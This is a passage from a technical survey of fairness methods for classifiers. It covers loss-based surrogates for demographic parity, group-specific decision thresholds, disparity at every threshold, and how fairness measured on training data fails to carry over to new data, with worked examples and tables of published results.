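Comparing the average log loss of only the people with label 1 does not guarantee equal true positive rates either. If all of them in group A score 0.6, their average loss is 0.51. If half of those in group B score 0.9 and half score 0.4, their average loss is also 0.51, because 0.9 × 0.4 equals 0.6 × 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, the true positive rate is 1 in group A and 0.5 in group B.

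Park and Kim (2024), in *Fair Class-Incremental Learning using Sample Weighting*, cite earlier experiments in which loss differences were a reasonable stand-in for the usual fairness metrics. For demographic parity, they instead multiply the average loss for each label by the share of the group that has that label, and require the results to be equal in both groups. In the example with scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the results for label 1 are 0.13 and 0.07, so the model correctly fails this condition. As stated, however, the condition is not sufficient for demographic parity, although Park and Kim say it is. If the model's scores approach 1 and 0, all the losses approach zero and the condition holds, while the disparity remains 0.3.

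The benchmark by Kliachkin and colleagues shows how far the two quantities can diverge. They compared four algorithms for constrained training, using a network with two hidden layers to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. The data were 17,917 census records from Oklahoma, the groups were white and non-white people, and the limit on the difference in loss was 0.005.

- The augmented Lagrangian method adjusts a multiplier as described above and adds a squared penalty on the violation.
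- A smoothed version of it also pulls the parameters towards a running average of their past values.
- Stochastic Ghost solves a small quadratic problem at each step, using several random batches.
- The switching subgradient method takes a step to reduce the loss if the constraint currently holds within a tolerance, and otherwise takes a step to reduce the violation.

Kliachkin and colleagues say that no existing algorithm has a convergence guarantee for a problem this general. The table shows averages over ten runs. The parity score is proportional to the disparity, so lower is better.

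| Method | Parity score, training | Parity score, test | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.209 |
| Penalty on accuracy difference | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.211 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.083 | 0.058 | 0.244 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.074 | 0.083 | 0.223 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.082 | 0.086 | 0.239 |
| Switching subgradient | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.212 |

Three of the constrained methods improved the parity score somewhat but made more errors. The switching subgradient method satisfied its constraint best, yet its parity score was no better than that of ordinary training. The validation results suggest that this method favoured the constraint over the loss, although Kliachkin and colleagues attribute its poor parity score to the reverse. With the chosen settings, it had a constraint violation of 0.003 and a cross-entropy of 0.567, compared with 0.007 and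 0.447 for the smoothed augmented Lagrangian. Keeping the groups' losses close together raised the overall loss and did not bring the groups' rates of positive decisions any closer.

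## Adjusting decision thresholds after training

The methods so far all change how the classifier learns. In post-processing, a bank instead trains on cross-entropy alone, then sets a separate decision threshold for each group by counting how many people in the group would be approved. Setting the thresholds involves no gradients, so the disparity needs no surrogate and the approximation gap is zero, but the sampling gap and the shift gap remain.

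### The most accurate pair of thresholds

Many pairs of thresholds produce the same disparity, but some cause more errors than others. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) derives the pair that causes the fewest. The derivation uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical result about the most powerful test with a given false alarm rate, but the rule also follows from considering one person at a time.

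Write η for the probability that a person has label 1, given the person's features and group. A no is wrong with probability η and a yes with probability 1 − η, so changing a no to a yes lowers the expected number of errors by 2η − 1. If group A's share of the N people is π_A, the same change in group A raises the disparity by 1/(Nπ_A). Now suppose that one unit of disparity counts as much as t units of error rate. A yes in group A is then worthwhile if 2η − 1 exceeds t/π_A. In group B a yes lowers the disparity, so there 2η − 1 only has to exceed −t/π_B. The best rule is therefore to accept if

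η > 1/2 + t/(2π_A) in group A, and η > 1/2 − t/(2π_B) in group B.

If group A is 70% of the population, group B is 30% and t = 0.06, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.06/1.4 = 0.543 for A and 0.5 − 0.06/0.6 = 0.4 for B. B's threshold moves more than twice as far as A's. Changing one decision shifts a smaller group's positive rate by more, so fewer decisions have to change there to shift the rate by a given amount.

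In practice, the user sets a limit on the disparity and searches for the t that meets it. Suppose the probabilities are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B.

| t | Threshold in A | Threshold in B | Yes in A | Yes in B | Disparity | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.288 |
| 0.060 | 0.543 | 0.400 | 0.571 | 0.500 | 0.071 | 0.293 |
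| 0.067 | 0.548 | 0.388 | 0.565 | 0.515 | 0.050 | 0.294 |
| 0.084 | 0.560 | 0.360 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.000 | 0.298 |

As t rises, A's threshold goes up and B's goes down, so the disparity never rises. The search can therefore find t by repeatedly halving a range. For a disparity limit of 0.05, the range starts at 0 and ends at 0.3, the value of t at which B's threshold reaches zero. At t = 0.15 the disparity is −0.20, so t is too large. At t = 0.075 the disparity is 0.027, which is lower than necessary, and at t = 0.0375 it is 0.138, which is too high. Further halving leads to t = 0.067. SearchFair finds its penalty weight in the same way, but it has to train a classifier at every step, whereas this search only recounts decisions.

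In the example, removing the first half of the disparity adds 0.003 to the error rate and removing the second half adds 0.008. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, prove that the trade-off curve of the optimal rules always has this convex shape. (One of their corollaries omits the 2 in the denominator of the shift, but the theorem behind it agrees with the formula above.) If many people have exactly the same score, the disparity can jump past the limit as t changes. The rule then has to choose at random among the people on the threshold.

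### What the rule assumes

The rule is optimal only if the scores are accurate probabilities. Cross-entropy encourages this, but a model with too few inputs or too little data can still be far off. Inaccurate scores don't prevent parity, because a user can count the acceptances in each group and adjust the thresholds until the rates match. But many pairs of thresholds give parity, and inaccurate scores can lead to a pair with a higher error rate. In the example, thresholds of 0.76 and 0.56 also give parity, with 30% of each group accepted, but the error rate is 0.348 instead of 0.298.

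The bank must also know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, and the people whose decisions it counts must resemble its future applicants. Preferably, these people should not be in the training data, because a flexible model is often overconfident on that data.

Even when a sample comes from the right population, its limited size makes the thresholds uncertain. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, show that this can reduce accuracy further than the limit itself does. This extra loss disappears if thresholds of 0.5 already satisfy the limit, since t is then zero. Otherwise, t is hardest to estimate when few people score near the thresholds, because a wide range of values of t then gives almost the same disparity. On the Adult data, their version of the method produced disparities close to the requested limits.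 The table shows averages over 1,000 repetitions.

| Limit | Measured disparity | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.008 | 0.209 |
| 0.04 | 0.033 | 0.203 |
| 0.08 | 0.074 | 0.197 |
| 0.14 | 0.135 | 0.192 |

### Objections to using group membership

Group thresholds can equalise the rates of positive decisions, which helps to satisfy the four-fifths rule. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calls this rule the dominant US test for adverse impact. But US law also prohibits disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group, and group thresholds do this openly. In employment, the U.S. Code (1995) lets an employer act on a professionally developed ability test that is not meant to discriminate, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cutoff scores on employment-related tests on the basis of race, religion or sex.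 *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) keeps a single threshold for everyone on the grounds that group thresholds are unlawful in many tightly regulated fields.

One way around the objection is to use the groups only in training. The theory of Zeng and colleagues covers this case too. With g again the probability of belonging to group A given the features, and η now based on the features alone, the threshold becomes

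1/2 + (t/2) × [g/π_A − (1 − g)/π_B].

With the same shares and t as before, the threshold is 0.529 for a person with g = 0.9 and 0.457 for a person with g = 0.4. Suppose group A is men, group B is women, and two women with these values of g each have a repayment probability of 0.5. The woman with g = 0.9, whose features are more typical of men, is refused a loan, while the other is approved.

*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) criticises group-blind classifiers that use group membership in training but not in prediction, including those trained with the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues. If other inputs correlate with group membership, such a classifier still treats the groups differently, but indirectly. It can also discriminate between members of the same group, and it generally gives a worse trade-off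 between accuracy and parity than setting a separate threshold for each group. This is a good argument against preferring group-blind methods on principle, but it does not make group thresholds lawful.

*CAFP* (2026) also avoids group labels, by running the trained model twice for each person, once with each possible group as an input, and averaging the two scores. This removes only the direct effect of the group input, so it does not guarantee demographic parity. The paper's aim is counterfactual fairness, which means that the decision about a person should not depend on their group.

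Organisations that buy their classifiers often see only the scores, so post-processing is one of the few things they can do. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six such adjustments on 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, which wants to identify students who are unlikely to finish so that advisers can contact them. The adjustments moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities, and small marginalised groups remained poorly served. Two of the six favoured groups that were already ahead, because the code used group size to define disadvantage.

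The threshold rule above avoids that last flaw because the measured disparity determines which group's threshold goes up. But the measured rate of positive decisions is noisy for small groups. In a group of 50 people, it can have a standard deviation of 0.07, which is larger than many limits on the disparity.

### Post-processing compared with fairness methods in training

It is hard to tell from published figures which approach is more accurate. On Adult, the thresholds of Zeng and colleagues had an error rate of 0.203 at a disparity of 0.033, and the steep sigmoid penalty of Yao and colleagues did slightly better, with 0.195 at 0.029. But the underlying models probably differed in quality, which could easily hide any difference between the fairness methods. With the loosest limit in the table above, the thresholds of Zeng and colleagues still had an error rate of 0.192 at a disparity of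 0.135, while the classifier that Yao and colleagues trained without a penalty had 0.162 at 0.182.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, designed a comparison that avoids this problem. They measured fairness by equalised odds disparity, not demographic parity disparity. They used five prediction tasks from US census surveys, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million records and four racial groups. For each task they trained 1,000 models, some ordinary, such as gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees), and others with an added fairness method, such as that of Agarwal and colleagues. The comparison then had four steps.

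1. For every model, choose the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy on validation data, with no limit on the disparity. Cruz and Hardt call this unprocessing, because it keeps a fair model's scores but drops the fairness of its decisions.
2. Keep the one model with the highest accuracy after step 1.
3. Choose new group thresholds for that model at each limit on the disparity, in steps of 0.01.
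4. Compare the results on test data with all 1,000 original models.

On every task, this one model with different thresholds matched or beat all the others at every level of disparity, within the 95% confidence intervals. Further experiments brought the total to 11,000 models and gave the same result.

However, on three of the five tasks the most accurate model in step 2 came from a fairness method, so ordinary training did not always produce the best scores, even though adjusting thresholds was enough to set the trade-off. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods may have benefited from using much more computation. Their datasets were large and tabular, so the result may not extend to small datasets or to images.

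Demographic parity should be easier to achieve with thresholds than equalised odds. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains that equalising true positive and false positive rates can require making some decisions at random, whereas the optimal rule under demographic parity always uses a separate threshold for each group. The experiments do not test this directly.

Post-processing can still fail badly in theory. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives a family of examples, including the following one. Half of all people have label 1. Group membership agrees with the label for 90% of people, and the only other input, x, agrees with it for 80%. When the two inputs conflict, the group is the better guide, so the classifier with the fewest errors accepts all of group A and none of group B. Post-processing that starts from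 these decisions cannot distinguish between people in the same group. It can equalise the odds only by accepting everyone with the same probability, which gives an error rate of 0.5. Deciding by x alone would also equalise the odds, with an error rate of 0.2.

The failure here comes from discarding the probabilities. In group A they are 0.97 for people with x = 1 and 0.69 for people with x = 0, and in group B they are 0.31 and 0.03 respectively. Thresholds of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B give exactly the same decisions as deciding by x alone.

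In a second example by Woodworth and colleagues, adjusting thresholds fails even when it is applied to scores. If the model is linear and can use only one input, training selects group membership. The scores then contain no information about the other input, x, and no choice of thresholds can recover it. The loss of accuracy would be smaller under demographic parity, where the best rule using both inputs has an error rate of 0.43, compared with 0.5 for scores based on the group alone. Woodworth and colleagues recommend training with a fairness constraint on half the data, then post-processing on the other half. Cruz and Hardt saw no such failures, probably because gradient boosting gives nearly correct probabilities on tabular data.

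### Training features for later thresholding

In June 2026, Sakata and Fukuchi tried to combine the two approaches in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*. They train a network so that later thresholding loses less accuracy, and the user can still change the limit without retraining.

The method starts from the thresholds at exact parity, which were 0.56 and 0.36 in the example with evenly spread probabilities. As the limit loosens, both thresholds move back towards 0.5. When a threshold passes a person's probability η, that person's decision changes to the one more likely to be right, which lowers the expected number of errors by |2η − 1|. In group B, the decision for someone with a probability of 0.37 changes almost immediately and lowers expected errors by 0.26, while the decision for someone with 0.49 changes last and lowers them by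 only 0.02. Accuracy therefore recovers fastest if the people between 0.5 and the parity threshold are close to the parity threshold.

This argument concerns the gain over the accuracy at parity, but the accuracy at parity can also fall. At parity both of these people get a yes, which is right with probability 0.37 for the first and 0.49 for the second. The theorem alone therefore does not show that the whole trade-off curve improves.

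The training objective is the sum of cross-entropy and a term for the distance to the parity threshold. One part of the network learns features that minimise this sum, while another learns to predict the label from those features using cross-entropy alone. Sakata and Fukuchi need a smooth surrogate to compute the gradient of the parity threshold because the threshold depends on counts of decisions. The surrogate affects only the features, since the final thresholds again come from counts.

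They tested the method on two sets of face photographs, CelebA and UTKFace, and on Adult and COMPAS. The table gives each method's hypervolume, the area between its trade-off curve and a reference point with low accuracy and high disparity, so higher is better. The last column shows the better of two methods that train a new model for each trade-off. The numbers after ± are standard deviations over five runs.

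| Dataset | Thresholds on ordinary scores | Thresholds on trained features | Separate model for each trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.726 ± 0.026 | 0.820 ± 0.005 | 0.773 ± 0.060 |
| UTKFace | 0.820 ± 0.020 | 0.858 ± 0.025 | 0.888 ± 0.024 |
| Adult | 0.785 ± 0.041 | 0.801 ± 0.038 | 0.755 ± 0.055 |
| COMPAS | 0.760 ± 0.084 | 0.816 ± 0.038 | 0.841 ± 0.074 |

The trained features improved on ordinary post-processing on all four datasets, but the gain exceeded one standard deviation only on the photographs. This fits with Cruz and Hardt, who found little room for improvement on tabular data. The method also had the fewest poor points along its curve on every dataset, by a second area measure. A single network that takes the desired trade-off as an input had the lowest hypervolume on every dataset. The new method does not yet handle equalised odds or more than two groups.

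### Parity at one threshold and at all of them

Group thresholds ensure parity only at the values where someone has checked the approval rates. If the bank later changes its thresholds, the disparity can return, just as it can after training with a penalty. Suppose half of group A scores 0.6 and half 0.4, while half of group B scores 0.9 and half 0.1. At a common threshold of 0.5, half of each group is approved, and the groups also have the same mean score. If the threshold moves to 0.7, nobody in group A is approved, and if it moves to 0.3, everyone in group A is, while half of group B is approved in both cases.

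*On the Maximal Local Disparity of Fairness-Aware Classifiers* (Jin, Li and Feng, 2024) proposes a metric for this problem. For any threshold s, let F_A(s) and F_B(s) be the shares of groups A and B that score s or less. The absolute disparity at s is |F_A(s) − F_B(s)|, and the metric is its maximum over all thresholds, which is 0.5 in the example.

This maximum can be large just because many people have almost the same score. On the Bank Marketing data, one classifier had a maximum of 0.118 because many scores were near 0.02. The metric therefore has a tolerance ε, so that a disparity that exists only in a very narrow range of thresholds doesn't count. For each threshold, the metric takes the smallest disparity at any threshold within ε of it, then reports the largest of these minima.

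An alternative is to measure the whole area between F_A and F_B. If the area is zero, the groups have the same distribution of scores and there is parity at every threshold. The difference in mean scores measures the same area, except that regions where F_A is higher cancel regions where F_B is higher. In the example, the difference in means is therefore zero, although the total area is 0.3. But even when the total area is small, the gap between F_A and F_B can be large over a narrow range of thresholds.

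Either measure can be used as a fairness penalty if a sigmoid replaces the step at each threshold. For the maximal disparity, Jin and colleagues find the threshold with the largest difference in each training batch and penalise the difference there. They tried multipliers of 5, 10, 20 and 50 for the sigmoid and found that 10 and 20 worked best. This is some evidence for Yao and colleagues' warning that very steep sigmoids make training harder.

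The next table gives the largest disparity at any threshold on test data, with ε = 0. For each method, Jin and colleagues chose the fairest model that kept at least 95% of the unpenalised model's average precision, a measure of how well the scores rank people. The two CelebA tasks are to predict whether a face is labelled "attractive" and whether the person has wavy hair.

| Penalty on | Adult | Bank Marketing | CelebA, attractive | CelebA, wavy hair |
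|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Difference in mean scores | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Area between distributions | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Maximal disparity | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

The penalty on the maximal disparity worked best on this metric, as one would expect, and on Adult it nearly halved the value left by the other two. It still left at least 0.11 on every task, so none of these classifiers would meet a limit of 0.05 at every threshold. (Jin and colleagues also report the difference in mean scores, but some of their values exceed the area between the distributions, which is impossible under their definitions.)

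Most banks don't need parity at every threshold. A bank that knows its applicants' groups can repeat the search for t whenever its lending policy changes. It can also map both groups' scores onto one common distribution, for example by giving the top tenth of each group the same scores, which produces parity at every common threshold without retraining. The penalties are more useful if the threshold changes often and the bank can't use group membership when it decides.

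## Fairness that holds on training data and fails on new data

Suppose a bank measures its new classifier's disparity on the training data by counting decisions, and finds that it is exactly zero. This measurement has no approximation gap because it uses the actual decisions rather than a surrogate. The disparity among new applicants from the same population can still be large, because the training data are only a sample and the bank chose the classifier for its results on that sample. The difference between the two disparities is the sampling gap.

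### Counting noise and selection

The measured disparity of a classifier fixed in advance varies by chance from sample to sample, with a variance of at most ¼(1/n_A + 1/n_B), where n_A and n_B are the numbers of people sampled from each group. With 1,000 people in group A and 100 in group B, the standard deviation can reach 0.052. Almost all of this variance comes from the smaller group, so adding 100 people to group B would lower the maximum standard deviation to 0.039, while adding 100 to group A would leave it at 0.052. With the original group sizes, even a classifier with no disparity in the population could have an average absolute disparity of 0.042 across samples.

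Counting noise alone overstates a classifier's disparity as often as it understates it, but choosing the classifier with the lowest measured disparity favors those whose disparity was understated. Suppose a bank trains twenty classifiers that all have a true disparity of 0.10, and measures each disparity with an independent error of standard deviation 0.05. On average, the lowest of the twenty measurements will be about 0.01. The bank would choose that classifier, and its disparity among new applicants would still be 0.10.

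Real classifiers measured on the same people have similar errors, which weakens the effect. But training with a fairness penalty compares far more than twenty candidates, because every change in the parameters produces a new classifier. A flexible model can also lower the penalty by changing the scores of particular people in the training data while hardly changing those of similar people outside it.

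### Measuring the gap on COMPAS and Adult

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, measured how much of the disparity appears only on new data. For a model w and a dataset S, they define

L(w, S) = | Σ_A f(x_i)/(n_A + 2) − Σ_B f(x_i)/(n_B + 2) |,

where f(x_i) is the model's output for person i, a number between 0 and 1. Adding 2 to each group size prevents division by zero and matters little in large groups. The fairness generalisation error is the average of

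L(W, S′) − L(W, S),

where S is the training data, W is the model trained on it, and S′ is a fresh sample of the same size. For a model fixed in advance, this average is zero. The definition therefore removes the counting noise and keeps only the effect of having trained on S.

The definition has no threshold, so it measures a difference in mean scores rather than in the share of yes decisions. DiffDP, one of the methods tested, adds this difference to the training loss. The penalty and the metric are therefore essentially the same quantity, and the experiment isolates the sampling gap.

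Laakom and colleagues trained neural networks on COMPAS and Adult, with sex or race as the group. For each training size n, they drew 21 random sets of 2n people and split each set in half 50 times, training on one half and testing on the other. Each result is an average over these 1,050 runs. They compared training without a fairness penalty to training with DiffDP, HSIC or Prejudice Remover, which are penalties for demographic parity. HSIC penalises a general measure of dependence between the model's output and the group, and Prejudice Remover penalises their mutual information, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

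On COMPAS with sex as the group, all four methods had a higher disparity on test data than on training data, especially when there were few training records. Compared with plain training, some of the penalties made this gap slightly smaller, while others made it larger and in some cases doubled it.

The gap between training and test disparity can grow even when the test disparity falls. If a penalty lowers the disparity from 0.15 to 0.01 on the training data and from 0.17 to 0.05 on the test data, the gap doubles from 0.02 to 0.04, but the disparity among new applicants is still much lower than before. The next table shows the test disparity of DiffDP on COMPAS.

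| Training records | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups by sex | 0.056 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| Groups by race | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

For race, ten times as many records reduced the disparity by a factor of 3.1, close to the √10 expected if nearly all of the remaining disparity came from sampling. Some of it is noise in the test set, which is as small as the training set. With groups of 200 and 50 and a standard deviation of 0.15 in the scores, even a perfectly fair model would have an average absolute difference of about 0.02 between the groups' mean scores.

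### A bound based on mutual information

Laakom and colleagues also prove upper limits on the gap. Write I(W; V) for the mutual information between the trained model W and V, the features and groups of the people in the training data. It is zero if the model is independent of these people and grows as the model retains more about them. In its simplest form, the bound is

gap ≤ √( (n/2) × E[(1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2))²] × I(W; V) ),

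where n is the total number of people and E is the average over the group sizes that random sampling could produce. V leaves out the true labels because demographic parity does not depend on them. The number of parameters does not appear either, so a large network can have a small gap if its weights depend little on the individual people in the training data.

For a fixed n and fixed mutual information, the bound is smallest when the groups are equal in size. With 1,000 people and mutual information of 1, the bound is 0.09 for two groups of 500 and 0.24 for groups of 900 and 100.

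This exaggerates the effect of imbalance, because the formula treats each of the 1,000 people as if changing their record could move them from one group to the other. The proof also has a weak step: it uses a limit on the variance of the disparity as if it also limited rare, very large values. If the group sizes are fixed in advance, McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about functions of independent data, avoids both problems. It gives

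gap ≤ √( ½(1/n_A + 1/n_B) × I ),

which is the largest possible standard deviation of the counting noise times √(2I). The two examples then give 0.045 and 0.075.

The mutual information between a network's weights and its training data is hard to compute, and it can be so large that either bound exceeds 1. Laakom and colleagues therefore derive a version that needs only the model's disparities. They pair people up and toss a coin to decide which member of each pair goes into the training data. The bound then depends on how much the disparities reveal about the coin tosses. On COMPAS, this version stayed above the measured gap and rose roughly in proportion to it. However, computing it requires data on held-out people from the same population, and anyone who has that data can measure the gap directly.

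### When a perfect fit leaves nothing to correct

Some fairness penalties stop working when a model fits its training data perfectly. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2022) studies this with MinDiff, a penalty in Google's TensorFlow toolkit. MinDiff compares the two groups' scores among people with label 1, to equalise false negative rates. A network that classifies every training image correctly has a false negative rate of zero in both groups, so the penalty has nothing to correct on the training data. The rates can still be far apart on new images.

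In one experiment, Veldanda and colleagues trained networks of different widths to predict whether the person in a CelebA photograph is blond. About 15% of the people are blond, and only 6% of those are men, so networks often misclassify blond men. Networks with a width of 11 or more could fit all the training data. The table shows test results without the penalty and with a penalty weight of 1.5.

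| Width | Fits all training data | Difference in false negative rates | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no | 0.488 → 0.371 | 0.047 → 0.055 |
| 9 | no | 0.448 → 0.424 | 0.053 → 0.055 |
| 19 | yes | 0.440 → 0.413 | 0.054 → 0.055 |
| 64 | yes | 0.425 → 0.416 | 0.050 → 0.054 |

The penalty reduced the difference by 0.117 in the narrowest network but by only 0.009 in the widest, which is within the margin of error. The training curves support the explanation. A wide network's cross-entropy and its difference in false negative rates had both reached zero on the training data by about step 20,000 of 48,000, and stayed there.

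Veldanda and colleagues point out that the argument does not apply to demographic parity. A model that gets every label right still has a disparity if positive labels are more common in one group, so a penalty on the disparity remains active. But a network that has memorised the training data can remove the disparity there by changing its decisions for particular people in that data, and its decisions for new people with similar features may not change.

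Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, had earlier applied the perfect-fit argument to several penalties, including one on the ratio of the groups' mean outputs. For that penalty, the argument holds only if positive labels are about equally common in both groups. The team trained networks to detect five conditions in 223,413 chest X-rays and compared men and women by AUC, the probability that a patient with the condition scores higher than one without it. The table gives the difference in AUC between the sexes, averaged over the five conditions.

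| Penalty | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Difference in loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalised odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Ratio of mean outputs | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude from the last column that penalties can make a model less fair on new data, but this is weak evidence because the test set has only 234 images. If each sex had 30 patients with a condition and 90 without, the difference between two AUCs of 0.85 would have a standard error of about 0.07. The validation set, with roughly 44,700 images, is much more reliable. The differences there were tiny with or without a penalty, which is good evidence that the penalties achieved little.

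Their face recognition experiment is more convincing. They changed a training setting so that the network would separate women's faces more clearly. On new photographs of people from the training data, this reduced the difference in accuracy between men and women from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points. For people who were not in the training data, it increased the difference from 4.2 to 8.1 points.

### Early stopping, weight decay and flooding

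One remedy is to keep the model from fitting its training data perfectly, and Veldanda and colleagues tested three ways to do so. Early stopping ends training once the cross-entropy on validation data has risen for a while. Weight decay is a standard form of regularisation. Flooding replaces the cross-entropy, L, with |L − b| + b for some small b, so gradient descent pushes the cross-entropy back up whenever it falls below b.

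After training, they chose a threshold for each group so that the groups' false negative rates differed by at most 0.10, then compared test errors on CelebA.

| Training method | Error, width 5 | Error, width 19 | Error, width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.92% | 6.51% | 5.76% |
| MinDiff | 6.36% | 6.54% | 6.07% |
| MinDiff, weight decay 0.001 | 5.82% | 6.53% | 5.08% |
| MinDiff, weight decay 0.1 | 6.15% | 5.82% | 6.57% |
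| MinDiff, early stopping | 6.37% | 5.63% | 4.70% |
| MinDiff, flooding with b = 0.1 | 6.30% | 5.25% | 4.67% |

With either early stopping or flooding, the widest network made about one fewer error per hundred people than when it was trained without a penalty. The penalty apparently helps once the network can no longer memorise everything. With early stopping, raising the penalty weight from 0.5 to 1.5 lowered the widest network's error from 5.45% to 4.70%, while without early stopping the same change raised it from 5.88% to 6.07%. The table has no row for early stopping without MinDiff, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from early stopping alone.

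The stopping criterion and the choice of regularization method matter, though. When Veldanda and colleagues used the total loss, including the penalty, to decide when to stop training, the widest network's error was 6.80% instead of 4.70%. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with artificial backgrounds, early stopping and weight decay worked well, but flooding helped little.

All these results concern false negative rates. Flooding is probably less useful for demographic parity, because a penalty on that disparity does not disappear when the cross-entropy reaches zero. Early stopping and weight decay limit memorisation in general, so they are more likely to help. Regularisation also determined whether the covariance constraint worked in the kernel experiments of Lohaus and colleagues.

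### Interpolation between groups

Chuang and Mroueh (2021), in *Fair Mixup*, proposed a penalty that is harder to satisfy by memorising people. It blends a random person x_A from group A with a random person x_B from group B into an artificial person

t x_A + (1 − t) x_B,

where t is between 0 and 1. Let μ(t) be the model's mean score for such blends. The ordinary penalty on mean scores is |μ(1) − μ(0)|, which depends only on the two ends. Fair Mixup instead penalises the total movement of μ along the way,

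∫ |μ′(t)| dt,

which is never smaller. If the mean score is 0.4 for group B, rises to 0.6 for half-and-half blends and falls back to 0.4 for group A, the ordinary penalty is zero but the Fair Mixup penalty is 0.4.

For a linear model's raw scores, μ is a straight line and the two penalties are equal, so the method can help only when scores are a nonlinear function of the inputs. In practice, each training batch uses one random value of t.

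Chuang and Mroueh compared the ordinary penalty with Fair Mixup on Adult, using a small neural network and ten random splits of the data. The ordinary penalty gave the better trade-off between disparity and average precision on the training data, but Fair Mixup gave the better trade-off on the test data. This reversal is direct evidence of a sampling gap, because both comparisons used the same metric and the same population. Fair Mixup also had the better trade-off on three CelebA tasks and on recognising toxic comments in a set of 22,835 online comments that mention Black or Asian people.

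The metric in these comparisons is again the difference in mean scores. As a check, Chuang and Mroueh also computed the disparity of actual decisions on Adult at nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and averaged the results. Fair Mixup was still best for demographic parity, but for equalised odds it did about as well as the ordinary penalty.

The blends may not resemble real people. A blend of a nurse and a clerk is partly each, and *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) notes that these artificial people belong to neither group. For images, Chuang and Mroueh therefore also blended features from a late layer of the network instead of the pixels, which improved the results further.

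### Balancing the groups

Laakom and colleagues' bound is smallest when the groups are of equal size, so they tried drawing half of every training batch from each group. The next table shows some of the resulting changes in test disparity, again measured with mean scores.

| Data | Training records | DiffDP | HSIC | Prejudice Remover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, sex | 250 | 0.056 → 0.042 | 0.101 → 0.059 | 0.128 → 0.106 |
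| COMPAS, sex | 2,500 | 0.026 → 0.003 | 0.098 → 0.008 | 0.136 → 0.126 |
| COMPAS, race | 2,500 | 0.017 → 0.005 | 0.055 → 0.016 | 0.151 → 0.142 |
| Adult, sex | 20,000 | 0.038 → 0.020 | 0.026 → 0.007 | 0.026 → 0.007 |
| Adult, race | 20,000 | 0.084 → 0.063 | 0.086 → 0.018 | 0.031 → 0.006 |

Balancing reduced the disparity in every case, by 6% to 92% in this table. Laakom and colleagues describe the reduction as an order of magnitude, which is true of only a few of the results.

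A smaller sampling gap probably does not explain the improvement. Without balancing, training with HSIC on COMPAS, with sex as the group, left a disparity of about 0.10 at every training size, whereas a sampling gap should shrink as the data grow. Most of that disparity was therefore probably present on the training data too, because the penalty was too weak. Balanced batches strengthen the penalty because HSIC is proportional to the square of the product of the two groups' shares. If one group makes up 20% of the data, balancing multiplies the penalty by about 2.4.

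The bound does not explain the improvement either, because n_A and n_B count the distinct people in the training data. Balanced batches and copied records, which Yao and colleagues tried, both repeat members of the smaller group without adding anyone new. To reduce the counting noise, the bank has to collect data on more people from the smaller group.

### Setting constraint weights on separate data

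In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018), Cotter, Gupta and colleagues adapt their two-player method for enforcing limits so that it also reduces the sampling gap. They split the data in two, using one part to update the model's parameters and the other only to count decisions and update the constraint weights. The model may still memorise the first part, but if its disparity on the second part is too high, the weight of the constraint rises.

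The second part influences the model only through a few weights, so the model has little opportunity to fit chance patterns in it. Cotter and colleagues prove an upper bound on the difference between the disparity in the second part and in the population, and this bound does not depend on the size of the model. With m constraints and N people in the second part, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to √(m/N), but its constants are large. For two groups of equal size, a limit on the disparity in both directions and 10,000 people in the second part, the theorem still allows a difference of more than 0.12 at 95% confidence.

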